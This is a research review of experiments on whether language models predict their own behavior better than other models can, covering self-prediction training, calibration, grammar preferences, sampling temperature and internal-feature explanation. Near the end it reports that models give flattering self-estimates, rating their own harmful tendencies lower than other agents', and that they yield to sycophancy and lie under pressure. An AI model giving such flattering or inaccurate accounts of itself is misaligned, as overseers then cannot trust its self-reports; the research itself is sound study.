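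Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but a model could do this by answering more randomly or choosing something implausible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both sets of questions in a way that these strategies couldn't explain. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers more often, but their entropy rose too, so they may just have been answering more randomly.

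Ackerman concludes that the post-training regimen appears to play a key role. That is plausible, but all three successful models come from OpenAI and may share more than their post-training. The game compares finished models, so it can't separate the effects of RL from those of SFT or DPO. It comes closer than concept injection to testing reuse, because the model has to work out an answer in order to avoid it.

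In Ackerman's other game, a model could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Some models tended not to delegate, which Ackerman attributes to RL from human feedback. RL can therefore change how a model uses its self-knowledge, so a poor score in such a game doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks it.

### A test of prediction at each stage

Reuse could be tested directly by having every checkpoint of one model predict its own choices in hypothetical cases. A brief search found no experiment that does this with a base model and its post-trained versions, though one may exist.

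The closest result concerns SFT alone. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to put an arbitrary word first or second in its reply to each. The training included no self-prediction questions, but afterwards the model was better at answering ones such as "What will my first word likely be?" This shows that self-prediction can improve without RL. But the researchers allowed only 50 possible answers, and they suggest that the model had learned to associate each prompt with its word. If so, it could answer correctly without running the process that would produce the reply.

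Any test that compares training stages would also have to account for changes in the model's own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on self-prediction improved their predictions but also changed their behavior. Each checkpoint's predictions should therefore be compared with that checkpoint's own choices. This is especially difficult for a base model, whose choices would belong to whichever character the prompt suggested.

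### Rewards without self-generated text

RL differs from SFT in two ways. It trains the model to favor better replies over worse ones, and it uses replies the model has just written. DPO also does the first but doesn't need the second. In OLMo, DPO was enough to spread the entropy gap to every format and to enable the model to detect injected concepts. SFT, which does neither, was enough to produce the gap in the assistant's turn and to get the model to talk in the first person as an AI. On this evidence, these differences begin before RL.

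RL might still add something that the OLMo checkpoints can't reveal, because it always comes after SFT and DPO and builds on their effects. None of these experiments applies RL directly to a base model. G. and Lindsey allow that learning from its own samples could give a model a qualitatively different kind of recognition. Long tasks would be a better test of this than short answers, because what the model writes early in a long task affects what it has to do later.

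The stage at which a default policy first appears is even less certain. The clearest sign of one was that the post-trained Llama model kept choosing the same few topics, but G. and Lindsey compared only the base and finished versions of that model. Running the same prompts on the OLMo checkpoints would show whether the narrowing of topics starts with SFT, DPO or only with RL.

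## Do models predict their own behavior better than other models trained on it?

Stich and Nichols's test for simulation requires quirks that no text records and that a theory of how assistants behave does little to predict, such as the second letter of a model's reply to a new question. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict such details of their own replies, and trained other models to predict the same details. Their experiment started the current line of research on self-prediction, although Kadavath and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2022 to see whether models know which questions they can answer.

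Binder and colleagues say a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. A model that gives 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4 isn't introspecting, because most models could work that out, and a model that names its maker has probably just been told. The definition requires privileged access to the fact but doesn't specify how the model gets it.

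### One question, from training to test

When the model to predict is Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers first record its most likely reply to prompts such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it replies "Togo", they quote the same question in a fresh conversation, ask what the second character of its response would be, and fine-tune it to answer "o". They repeat this for about 30,000 examples covering properties of its replies such as the first word, whether a number is even, or whether the model chose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

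GPT-4o then gets the same training, with Llama's answers as the correct ones, so it learns to answer "o" here even if it would itself have named Nepal. The first round of training slightly changes how Llama behaves, so GPT-4o trains on the replies Llama gives after that round. If this makes any difference, it should help GPT-4o.

The test uses kinds of questions that neither model saw in this training. The training questions involve countries, colors, Wikipedia sentences, school science, and choices about wealth and power. The test questions involve animals, lists of words, stories, academic exams, and choices about short-term rewards and survival. If Llama continues "fish, dog, panda" with "lion", both models should answer "i".

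Two restrictions make the task harder. The model has to predict a property of its reply rather than the whole reply, because otherwise it could ignore the hypothetical and just reply. It also can't write out any reasoning, because once it had written "lion", it would only have to read off a letter. It has to choose the animal and find the letter before it produces any text.

### The advantage

Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly only 36.6% of the time, so the first gap can't be explained by GPT-4o simply being worse at this kind of task. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than other models did.

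The peer-reviewed version of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown, which shows that the averages of about 50% combine very different results. After training, GPT-4o was right 92.3% of the time about whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be one of two given letters, but only 8.8% of the time about the third word of its reply. Models predicted their own behavior better than other models did for most properties and kinds of question, except for GPT-3.5, which had no advantage on the kinds of question used in training.

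A reader commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' forum post about their results, objected that 50% seems low for a model predicting its own behavior. The researchers answered that models do much better when asked to reproduce a whole reply, and that GPT-3.5 can do this fairly well but struggles to extract a property from the reply. GPT-3.5's tiny advantage may therefore reflect trouble finding the letter rather than settling on a reply. The researchers added that OpenAI's models sometimes give different replies to the same prompt even when set to choose the most likely one, so no predictor could score 100%.

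### Was the other model a good enough predictor?

The comparison shows privileged access only if the outside model does about as well as an informed outsider can. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama only from 30.8% to 35.2%, after which it stopped improving. That is slightly better than in the main comparison but still far below Llama's 48.5%. In the forum discussion, the researchers said self-prediction had also levelled off in earlier, unpublished runs. They suggest that the extra training mainly brings out an ability the model already has.

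The outside model was trained on the same prompts as the model predicting itself. These prompts asked what "you" would reply, even though the correct answers described a different model. Binder and colleagues later replaced "you" with "another model" for GPT-4o predicting GPT-4, but accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself.

But it is doubtful that the outside models learned to predict another model rather than themselves. After GPT-4o trained only on Llama's answers, its predictions across all tasks matched Llama's actual replies 32% of the time and its own replies 42% of the time. After Llama trained only on GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the replies of the GPT-4o model it was meant to predict 37% of the time and its own replies 45% of the time.

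This looks like the human error of assuming that other people would choose as we would. It suggests that the models' own way of replying strongly affects their predictions, even when they are trained to predict another model. It also makes them a weak comparison, because a predictor that keeps falling back on its own habits may not be using everything it has learned about the target. A system designed to predict Llama might do better than GPT-4o did. Llama could also be hard for GPT-4o to predict because the two models are so different, and later studies have taken up this objection.

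The outside model also had less information than the definition requires. It saw examples of the target's behavior but not all the data the target was trained on, so the target could have remembered facts about itself from earlier training. Binder and colleagues argue against this, noting that the models predicted themselves poorly before the extra training. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, Llama 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%, roughly what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of question.

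Those scores understate how well the untrained models could predict their own behavior, because the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and every refusal counted as a wrong answer. Comparing how often the untrained predictions matched each model's replies is a better check, since refusals lower all the match rates alike. GPT-3.5's predictions matched GPT-4's replies 20% of the time and its own only 16% of the time. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's predictions matched their own replies only slightly more often than the other models' replies. Llama's predictions matched its own replies 30% of the time and the other models' 22% to 24% of the time, so it may have had some self-knowledge from the start. Self-knowledge from earlier training seems unlikely to explain the other three models' advantage.

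### Predicting how often

In training, the models saw only the most likely answer to each question. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, its training example for the second letter is "a". The example doesn't show that "e" would be right 30% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' predictions also had the right frequencies. They sampled 20 replies and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts, and measured the average gap between how often a property occurred and how often the model predicted it.

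When Llama predicted the second letter of its own animal names, its calibration gap was 8.7 percentage points, down from 23.0 before training. When GPT-4o made the same predictions about Llama, the gap was 21.3 points. GPT-4o was also better calibrated about itself than Llama was about GPT-4o on all four properties tested. The difference was largest for questions about whether GPT-4o would choose a particular ethical stance, where GPT-4o's gap was 6.9 points and Llama's was 42.4.

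Llama's results were less consistent. It was well calibrated when predicting the first word of its replies, with a gap of 3.1 points. For its ethical stances, the gap was 25.3 points, worse than the 19.5 points of the other model trained to predict Llama's behavior. On multiple-choice answers, Llama did only slightly better than before training.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing its own probabilities. One reader compared the model to a function whose workings we can't see. If we run the function many times and record the last digit of each result, we can find out how often each digit occurs without understanding the function. The models' predictions could have the right frequencies for the same reason, if each one depends on whatever produces the model's ordinary replies.

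This objection matters more for introspection than for simulation. A person can predict how often she would choose each option without knowing the odds, by simulating the choice many times, if her simulated decisions vary as her real ones do. A theory learned from the most likely answers would lack information about these frequencies, so the calibration results favor reuse, more clearly for GPT-4o than for Llama.

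### Changing the behavior

If a model's predictions depend on the process that produces its replies, they should change when that process changes. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary questions, none of which asked for a prediction. On new prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

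The results varied widely by property and model. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched each model's old and new behavior.

| Property of the reply | GPT-4o, old | GPT-4o, new | Llama 70B, old | Llama 70B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5 | 43.6 | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| Second character | 23.7 | 33.8 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Third character | 18.3 | 24.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| Ethical stance | 24.0 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
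| Among the given options | 33.6 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 30.4 |

The last two rows come from yes-or-no questions. If the correct answer has changed from yes to no, any prediction that doesn't match the old behavior must match the new, so the two figures add up to 100% and random guessing would give 50% for each. GPT-4o clearly did better than chance, but most of Llama's predictions about its multiple-choice answers still described its old behavior.

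There is a simpler explanation for at least some of these results. Fine-tuning on Claude's replies changes what the model is likely to write after ordinary questions, and that change could easily carry over to hypothetical questions, because each one quotes an ordinary question in full. The model's predictions would then shift along with its behavior even if it had no information about how it behaves.

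This would explain the first row well. The correct prediction there is the first word of the real reply, so a change in which words are likely after a certain question would be enough, and both models' predictions did shift strongly toward the new behavior. It can't fully explain the results for ethical stances, where the model replies "A" or "B" but predicts "true" or "false". Making "A" more likely doesn't by itself make "true" more likely, so the new choice has to affect the prediction through some step that works out what choosing A would mean.

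But fine-tuning might have taught the model something more general, such as a preference for long-term rewards, which it could apply both when choosing and when describing what it would choose. Another model might learn the same preference from Claude's replies. Binder and colleagues think another model's behavior would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, but they don't report testing one. A simple control would be to ask the fine-tuned model how some other model would answer the quoted question. If those predictions shifted just as much, the change would not be specific to self-prediction.

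Without such a control, the experiment is weaker evidence than the comparison between models. It still suggests that predictions and replies share some processing, since training on replies alone changed both. But the link was fragile, and models trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's replies began to lose the ability to predict themselves at all.

### Where self-prediction fails

Accuracy falls quickly after the start of a reply. Llama correctly predicted the first character of its replies 63.7% of the time, the second 47.7% and the third 30.0%. For whole words, its accuracy fell from 67.3% for the first to 12.2% for the second and 6.1% for the third.

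Most models did no better than always giving the most common answer when they had to predict a property of their own long replies, such as the name of a story's main character, the approximate word count of an explanation, or whether a film review would be favorable. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model would have to work out too much of the reply before producing its first token.

One reader thought the film reviews should have been easy to predict. A person who knows she dislikes violent films can predict that she will pan a slasher film without first composing the review. The models failed, which suggests they have little general knowledge about themselves to use when they can't work out the reply itself. But the prompts gave little more than a film's title, year, country, genre and director, so a model may have had no settled opinion to predict.

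Most models also failed to predict their own *sycophancy*, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. For example, they couldn't tell whether they would change an answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" Binder and colleagues left such questions out of the comparison between models because a model that can't predict a property at all can't show an advantage in predicting it.

Training on self-prediction also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it, while a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The only clear improvement, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on questions about which token it would produce next, which are very close to what it had practiced. The training didn't significantly improve its ability to tell whether a user's hints had biased its answer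 or whether its answer was correct. It also remained poor at coordinating with copies of itself, which should be easy for a model that can reliably predict its own choices.

### Simulating itself or just answering the question

In the forum discussion, skeptics suggested that fine-tuning had only taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". On this view, a model asked to predict the second letter of its reply treats the question as "What is the second letter of the next animal?" It selects an animal and gives the second letter without writing the animal's name, just as a model can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". It predicts its own replies better than other models do because the correct animal is, by definition, the one it would have named.

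The researchers accepted that something like this might be happening, and one of them agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. They speculate that the models simulate their own reply and then reason about it. They think a model can learn true facts about itself this way, much as a person might discover her moral views by imagining having to act in a trolley problem.

The skeptics' explanation is a problem for anyone who thinks introspection requires a model to represent itself. It is much less of a problem for Gordon's version of simulation theory, which doesn't require introspection. A model that works out what comes after "panda" in order to predict its own reply would be doing roughly what Gordon describes, without needing a theory of how it usually behaves.

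Hurley's distinction between use and reuse makes the case less clear. If the model treats the prompt as an ordinary question about animals, it is only using its normal way of answering, and only the researchers would regard the result as a prediction. To reuse that process, the model would have to treat the quoted question as hypothetical and run the process for a different purpose. The experiment can't distinguish use from reuse, because the model would give the same letters either way. Asking a model that is playing a pirate how it would answer as its usual self would be more informative, because a model that ignored the hypothetical would give the pirate's answer, which would often be wrong.

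Neither explanation requires the models to recognize their own replies. They never had to pick those replies out, and the experiment gave them no reason to represent the process that produced the replies as their own.

The experiment also doesn't show where that process came from. All the models were chat models that had already been post-trained before they received supervised training on self-prediction. Without a base model for comparison, we can't tell whether the advantage depends on RL, on some other stage of post-training, or on nothing that post-training adds. Two base models would also continue a list of animals differently, and each might learn to predict its own continuations better than the other could. That would show that a network can use its own tendencies to make predictions, but not that those tendencies amount to a default policy.

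A default policy would have to be specific to the assistant role, and Binder and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with other characters. They did give a second model the same examples of the first model's behavior, as a fair test of Kulveit's prediction requires. A complete test would also require training both models to predict how the first one plays someone else, such as Kennedy. If the first model's advantage were just as large for Kennedy, it would come from the network's ability to run any character it can play, as the simulator view would lead us to expect.

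## Has the self-prediction advantage held up in later tests?

In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, Llama predicted its own replies much better than GPT-4o predicted them, but a model more like Llama might have done as well as Llama did. Later researchers have changed the comparison model, the behavior to predict and the definition of privileged access, and most have found no clear advantage for self-prediction.

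### Predicting a near-identical model

Suppose model A predicts what it would order in a hundred cafés, using only general impressions from its training text. The same text shaped its actual orders, so its predictions are right 70% of the time. The same predictions are right about an unrelated model only 55% of the time. A researcher who compared these figures might conclude that A has privileged access to its own choices. Now suppose she trains a twin of A on the same text, starting from different random weights. If A's predictions are also right about the twin 70% of the time, the 15-point gap comes from the unrelated model being less similar to A, rather than from privileged access.

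Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection to Binder's comparison and designed an experiment that controls for similarity. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A language model's preference between two sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives them:

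ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", to be answered with 1 or 2, and measured how strongly its answer favored the first sentence:

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out.

If a model can introspect on its preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. The researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, including base models, post-trained models, and copies of OLMo that differed only in their random seed. For every pair of models, they correlated one model's answers with the other's probabilities over 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. They then tested whether a model's answers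 matched its own probabilities better than similarity between models alone would predict.

The self-prediction advantage did not hold up. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities statistically significantly better than those of a copy with a different seed, the base or post-trained version of the same model, or another model in its family. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models. An experiment on predicting the next word led to the same conclusion.

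The models understood the questions, since all of them chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance. But their answers agreed only weakly with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models may therefore use different knowledge to answer questions about sentences than to write them.

This result is a good reason to doubt comparisons between unrelated models, but it doesn't directly contradict Binder's result. The models in this test weren't trained to report on themselves, and Binder's models needed that training. The prompts were also about English, so a model could reasonably answer from text about grammar in its training data without using its own preferences.

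### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter definition of introspection in response to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan. Comşa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling *temperature*, which controls how often the sampling program picks unlikely tokens, was high or low. They counted a correct judgment as "lightweight" introspection if the temperature had helped cause it.

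Song and colleagues objected that this would also count someone who learns she has a fever by reading a thermometer that another person used on her while she slept. They define introspection as learning about one's internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that guesses its sampling temperature by reading a sentence it wrote doesn't meet this definition, because anyone else could read the sentence too.

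Taken literally, the definition might also exclude Binder's result, because an outsider who wants to know the second letter of Llama's reply can just ask Llama the original question. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that result as evidence of privileged access. Their definition is useful for deciding whether a model's self-reports are worth having, but less useful for finding out whether the model simulates its own choices. A person can predict her order by imagining herself in the café, even if an outsider could find out by taking her there.

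GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models each wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and reported whether their temperature was high or low. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Three of them also reported "high" more often for the fictional animals. The models' answers seem to have been based on how creative the sentence was.

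In a second study, each model judged the temperature used to generate its own sentences and other models' sentences. Models were no more accurate on their own sentences, whether they made the judgment immediately after writing or read the sentence later in a separate prompt. But accuracy was never better than chance, so the task couldn't have revealed an advantage even if the models had one.

Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a model about, because the sampling program applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network can detect it only through the tokens that result. A model might detect that those tokens are surprising, since G. and Lindsey found that Llama's internal activity tracks surprise. The models tested here either had no such information or didn't use it well enough to beat chance.

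### Explaining internal features

The main positive result since Binder's is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Its "Privileged Access Hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. This is a weaker requirement than outperforming a near-identical model, and it concerns the model's internal activity as well as its replies.

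In their main experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, the target model. One direction might become active when the input contains "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris", and its correct description would be "city names". The researchers inserted each direction into an explainer model's input in place of an ordinary token and trained the explainer to produce the description. They then tested the explainer on 1,550 new directions and on two kinds of input it had not trained on: whole patterns of activity and the differences between two patterns.

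The scores below run up to 100. For the new directions, another language model judged how closely each description matched the correct one. For the other two tests, a model used the description to predict where the direction would be active, and the score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

| Explainer | New directions | Whole patterns | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
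| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the nearest training example | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The target model explained itself better than Qwen3 8B explained it, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size did. The difference was largest on whole patterns, where Qwen did worse than a method that only copied the description of the most similar training example.

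But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with different weights, explained the target about as well as the target explained itself. The post-trained version also did about as well on new directions and only slightly worse on the other tests. Li and colleagues report that explainers do better the more they resemble the target. By the standard of the grammar experiment, these results are evidence that similar models have an advantage over dissimilar ones, not that the target has access that similar models lack.

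Part of the advantage also comes from how the explainer receives the information. Qwen and the larger Llama use vectors of a different size from the target's, so they have to learn to translate the target's vectors. When the researchers first trained the larger Llama's translation to align the two models' activity (the "with alignment" row), its score on whole patterns rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Models closely related to the target can also interpret its activity, though the target has an obvious head start.

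Li and colleagues trained the target, a base model, to write explanations without first training it to be an assistant. So whatever advantage it had over Qwen didn't depend on having a default policy or on RL. This supports the suspicion that Binder's advantage might also appear in base models, although describing a feature is a different task from predicting a choice.

Li and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in two other tasks. In one, the explainer predicted how a model's output would change if researchers replaced part of that model's internal activity. In the other, it predicted whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, would change the model's answer. Two groups tested this second task, which is about outward behavior, much more widely in 2026.

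### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models on nine kinds of questions about their own behavior, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, or how often their code would contain a certain feature. To score well, a model has to do better than a simple rule that always predicts the model's most common or average result.

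Current models can predict their own behavior to some extent, but they make surprising mistakes. Adding a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem made GPT-5.5 change its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro do the same in all ten. Both had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a coding problem would call a built-in function such as max(), because that was the idiomatic choice. That would have been a reasonable prediction about programmers in general, but only one of the model's five sampled solutions called such a function.

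Zeng and colleagues then used RL to reward models for accurate predictions about themselves. This improved the overall scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on new problems, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. SFT on the same data didn't produce such broad improvement. RL may therefore be a better way to teach self-prediction. But because this training rewarded the predictions directly, the result doesn't show that the RL developers normally use to train an assistant improves self-prediction.

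To find out whether the improved models were using privileged access, Zeng and colleagues trained them to predict how likely a change in the prompt was to change another model's answer. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. A self-prediction advantage did appear in this task when they compared Qwen with GPT-OSS, but not consistently across pairs. They conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself. Because the result depends on which models researchers compare, one pair is a poor basis for a general conclusion either way.

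Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a much wider range of situations. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations, then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The prediction task is to judge whether an edit like this would substantially change how often the behavior occurs.

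The test of privileged access used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which were trained to predict themselves and each other on 23,944 examples in each case. The test set had 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Both models had read the conversation they were making a prediction about. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

This contradicts part of Li and colleagues' result, because they found an advantage with the same pair of models when the edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest two possible explanations. The advantage might be fragile, and they note that Binder found none for hints with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Or a model might have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use information that only it has. It could learn the general pattern quickly when all the questions are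 about hints, but might need far more data for such varied behavior. If this second explanation is right, an advantage should appear as the training data grows.

Self-prediction training could have changed Qwen so much that it was predicting an earlier version of itself. To test this, a variant of the training added a KL penalty, which kept Qwen's ordinary behavior nearly unchanged. Its predictions didn't improve, so this kind of change is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage.

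There may also have been little private information to use. All four trained predictors did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 or slightly worse, though Claude saw only the conversation and had no special training on either model. Giving Claude tools for reading Gemma's or Qwen's internal activity didn't improve its predictions. The researchers checked the written descriptions that one of these tools produces for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, and found the cause explicitly stated in only three cases. The relevant information could be somewhere these tools don't cover, such as the weights. But if it isn't in the activity, a model can't get it by inspecting that activity either.

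### Predicting behavior across many situations

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way, which is broader than predicting a single response. It covers 12 model configurations from six developers, including three leading models that were each run with and without written reasoning. The nine sets of tests cover sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and other behavior. In the sycophancy test, a model predicts how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates across the subjects, so a model does well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often.

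| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its record in other cases | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's prediction of the model, given the same record | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact questions | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | +0.28 |
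| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior, averaged | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between its answers about itself and its answers about AI agents in general was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, so the useful information was in the record.

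Comparing a model's answers with the average of other models' answers is somewhat unfair, because averaging removes some random error. A better check is to compare each model's answers with its own behavior and then with the behavior of each of the other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, an advantage of only 0.02. Answers about AI agents in general showed a similar advantage. The leading models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

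A result like this would mean little if all models behaved alike. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a test of general knowledge was specific to each model, so models had almost no distinctive behavior to predict there. The figure was as high as 97% in tests where models act as agents over several steps, but in those tests the model had to predict a long interaction after seeing only the opening situation. The failure is easier to interpret in the five single-turn tests, where the model saw everything that defined the situation.

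After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.12. This correlation could reflect the model's knowledge of its own tendencies, but it could also come from reading the questions more carefully.

Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. When a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description of the situation gave rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The lower rates could hide some self-knowledge if a model knows its tendencies but won't admit them. However, understating every rate by the same amount wouldn't affect the correlation, and several attempts to get around the models' reluctance didn't show that they were generally withholding knowledge.

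### Describing a model well enough to copy it

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked whether a model could describe itself well enough for another model to make the same choices. Ten models each wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers put each description in another model's prompt. They compared the two models' answers to 110 two-option questions, such as whether a rich nation should help its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest.

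A model's description of itself didn't help another model make the same choices. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two runs of the same model scored 0.979, and unrelated models scored about 0.89. Adding a self-description to the other model's prompt slightly lowered its similarity to the model that wrote it, on average, whether the description was 100 words long or 2,000. Listing the first model's actual answers raised the similarity to about 0.96, so the prompt could influence the other model's choices. But when the researchers first gave a model an explicit set of preferences to follow, its self-description transferred those preferences almost as well as the original instructions did.

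As Babu and colleagues recognize, a failure to transfer isn't evidence against privileged access. A model might be able to predict its own choices without being able to describe the preferences behind them, or its description might be accurate but too general to answer 110 specific questions.

One of their experiments comes closer to a test of privileged access. A model received a list of its own recorded choices and described the system that had made them. Another model wrote a description from the same list. The researchers then ran the first model with each description in its prompt and measured how similar its choices were to its usual ones. The similarity was 0.781 with its own description and 0.771 with the other model's, which isn't a significant difference. The scores rose to 0.852 and 0.846 when the researchers used more reliable choices. But they never told the first model that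 the choices were its own, so it had no reason to use any privileged access it might have. The result shows only that having made the choices didn't automatically help the model describe the system behind them.

The study is more informative about default policies. A model's choices were very similar from one run to the next and clearly different from other models' choices, even though the prompt specified only a generic assistant. The similarity was still 0.960 when the researchers removed that prompt. They had selected questions on which models were consistent and disagreed with one another, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary questions. Still, we would expect this pattern if each model has its own way of choosing as an assistant. Having its own way of choosing evidently doesn't enable a model to write useful instructions for choosing the same way.

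### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows. *The Quine Test* is absent because it doesn't test privileged access.

| Study | What the model reports | Trained to report it? | Main comparison | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Details of short replies | Yes | Unrelated models | Yes, for many details |
| Song and colleagues, on grammar | Preferences between sentences | No | Near-identical models | No |
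| Song and colleagues, on temperature | Sampling temperature | No | Other GPT and Gemini models | No, with accuracy at chance |
| Li and colleagues | Internal features | Yes | Related and unrelated models | Over unrelated models only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Effects of changed prompts | Yes | Unrelated models | In one pair |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of changed prompts | Yes | Unrelated models | No |
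| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates of behavior across situations | Not in the main tests | Many other models | Almost none |

The length and breadth of the behavior seem to matter. A model may have worked out the first word of a reply by the time it has to predict it, but it can't have worked out a long conversation or its average behavior in hundreds of situations. *Strangers to Themselves* gives much the same explanation. It reports an experiment in which four models were trained on records of their own behavior. Training on single prompts improved their predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

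Training seems necessary for a large advantage, but not sufficient. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 40.1 at describing its own features without training and 76.2 after it. Yet in Karvonen's experiment, Qwen and Llama trained on thousands of examples of their own behavior and neither gained an advantage over the other. Training may teach a model to report information it already has, but when that information isn't available, the model can only learn patterns that any capable outsider could learn.

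It also matters whether outsiders can see the evidence. Anyone who reads a conversation can notice a misleading hint or a suggestive parameter name, and Claude predicted their effects well from the text alone. A direction in Llama's internal activity is much harder for an outsider to interpret. That may explain why the self-prediction advantage Li found was so large for features, but it doesn't explain why Li also found one for hints.

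Defenders of privileged access can reply that failures on hard tasks don't refute success on easy ones. Binder claimed that models can learn to predict some details of their own short replies, and a model can do this and still know no more than an outsider about how often it gives in to users. Most of the negative results since then concern broader behavior or models that weren't trained to predict themselves, so they limit Binder's finding without overturning it.

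The reply works only if we can tell which tasks are hard without checking whether an advantage appeared. Otherwise, it would excuse every failure. The grammar task was short and the models answered most questions correctly, so neither length nor difficulty can explain the result. Defenders can explain it only by the lack of training or the wording of the questions. Karvonen's task was also within the models' ability, and they had plenty of training, so the best remaining explanation is that they had no useful private information or hadn't yet learned to use it.

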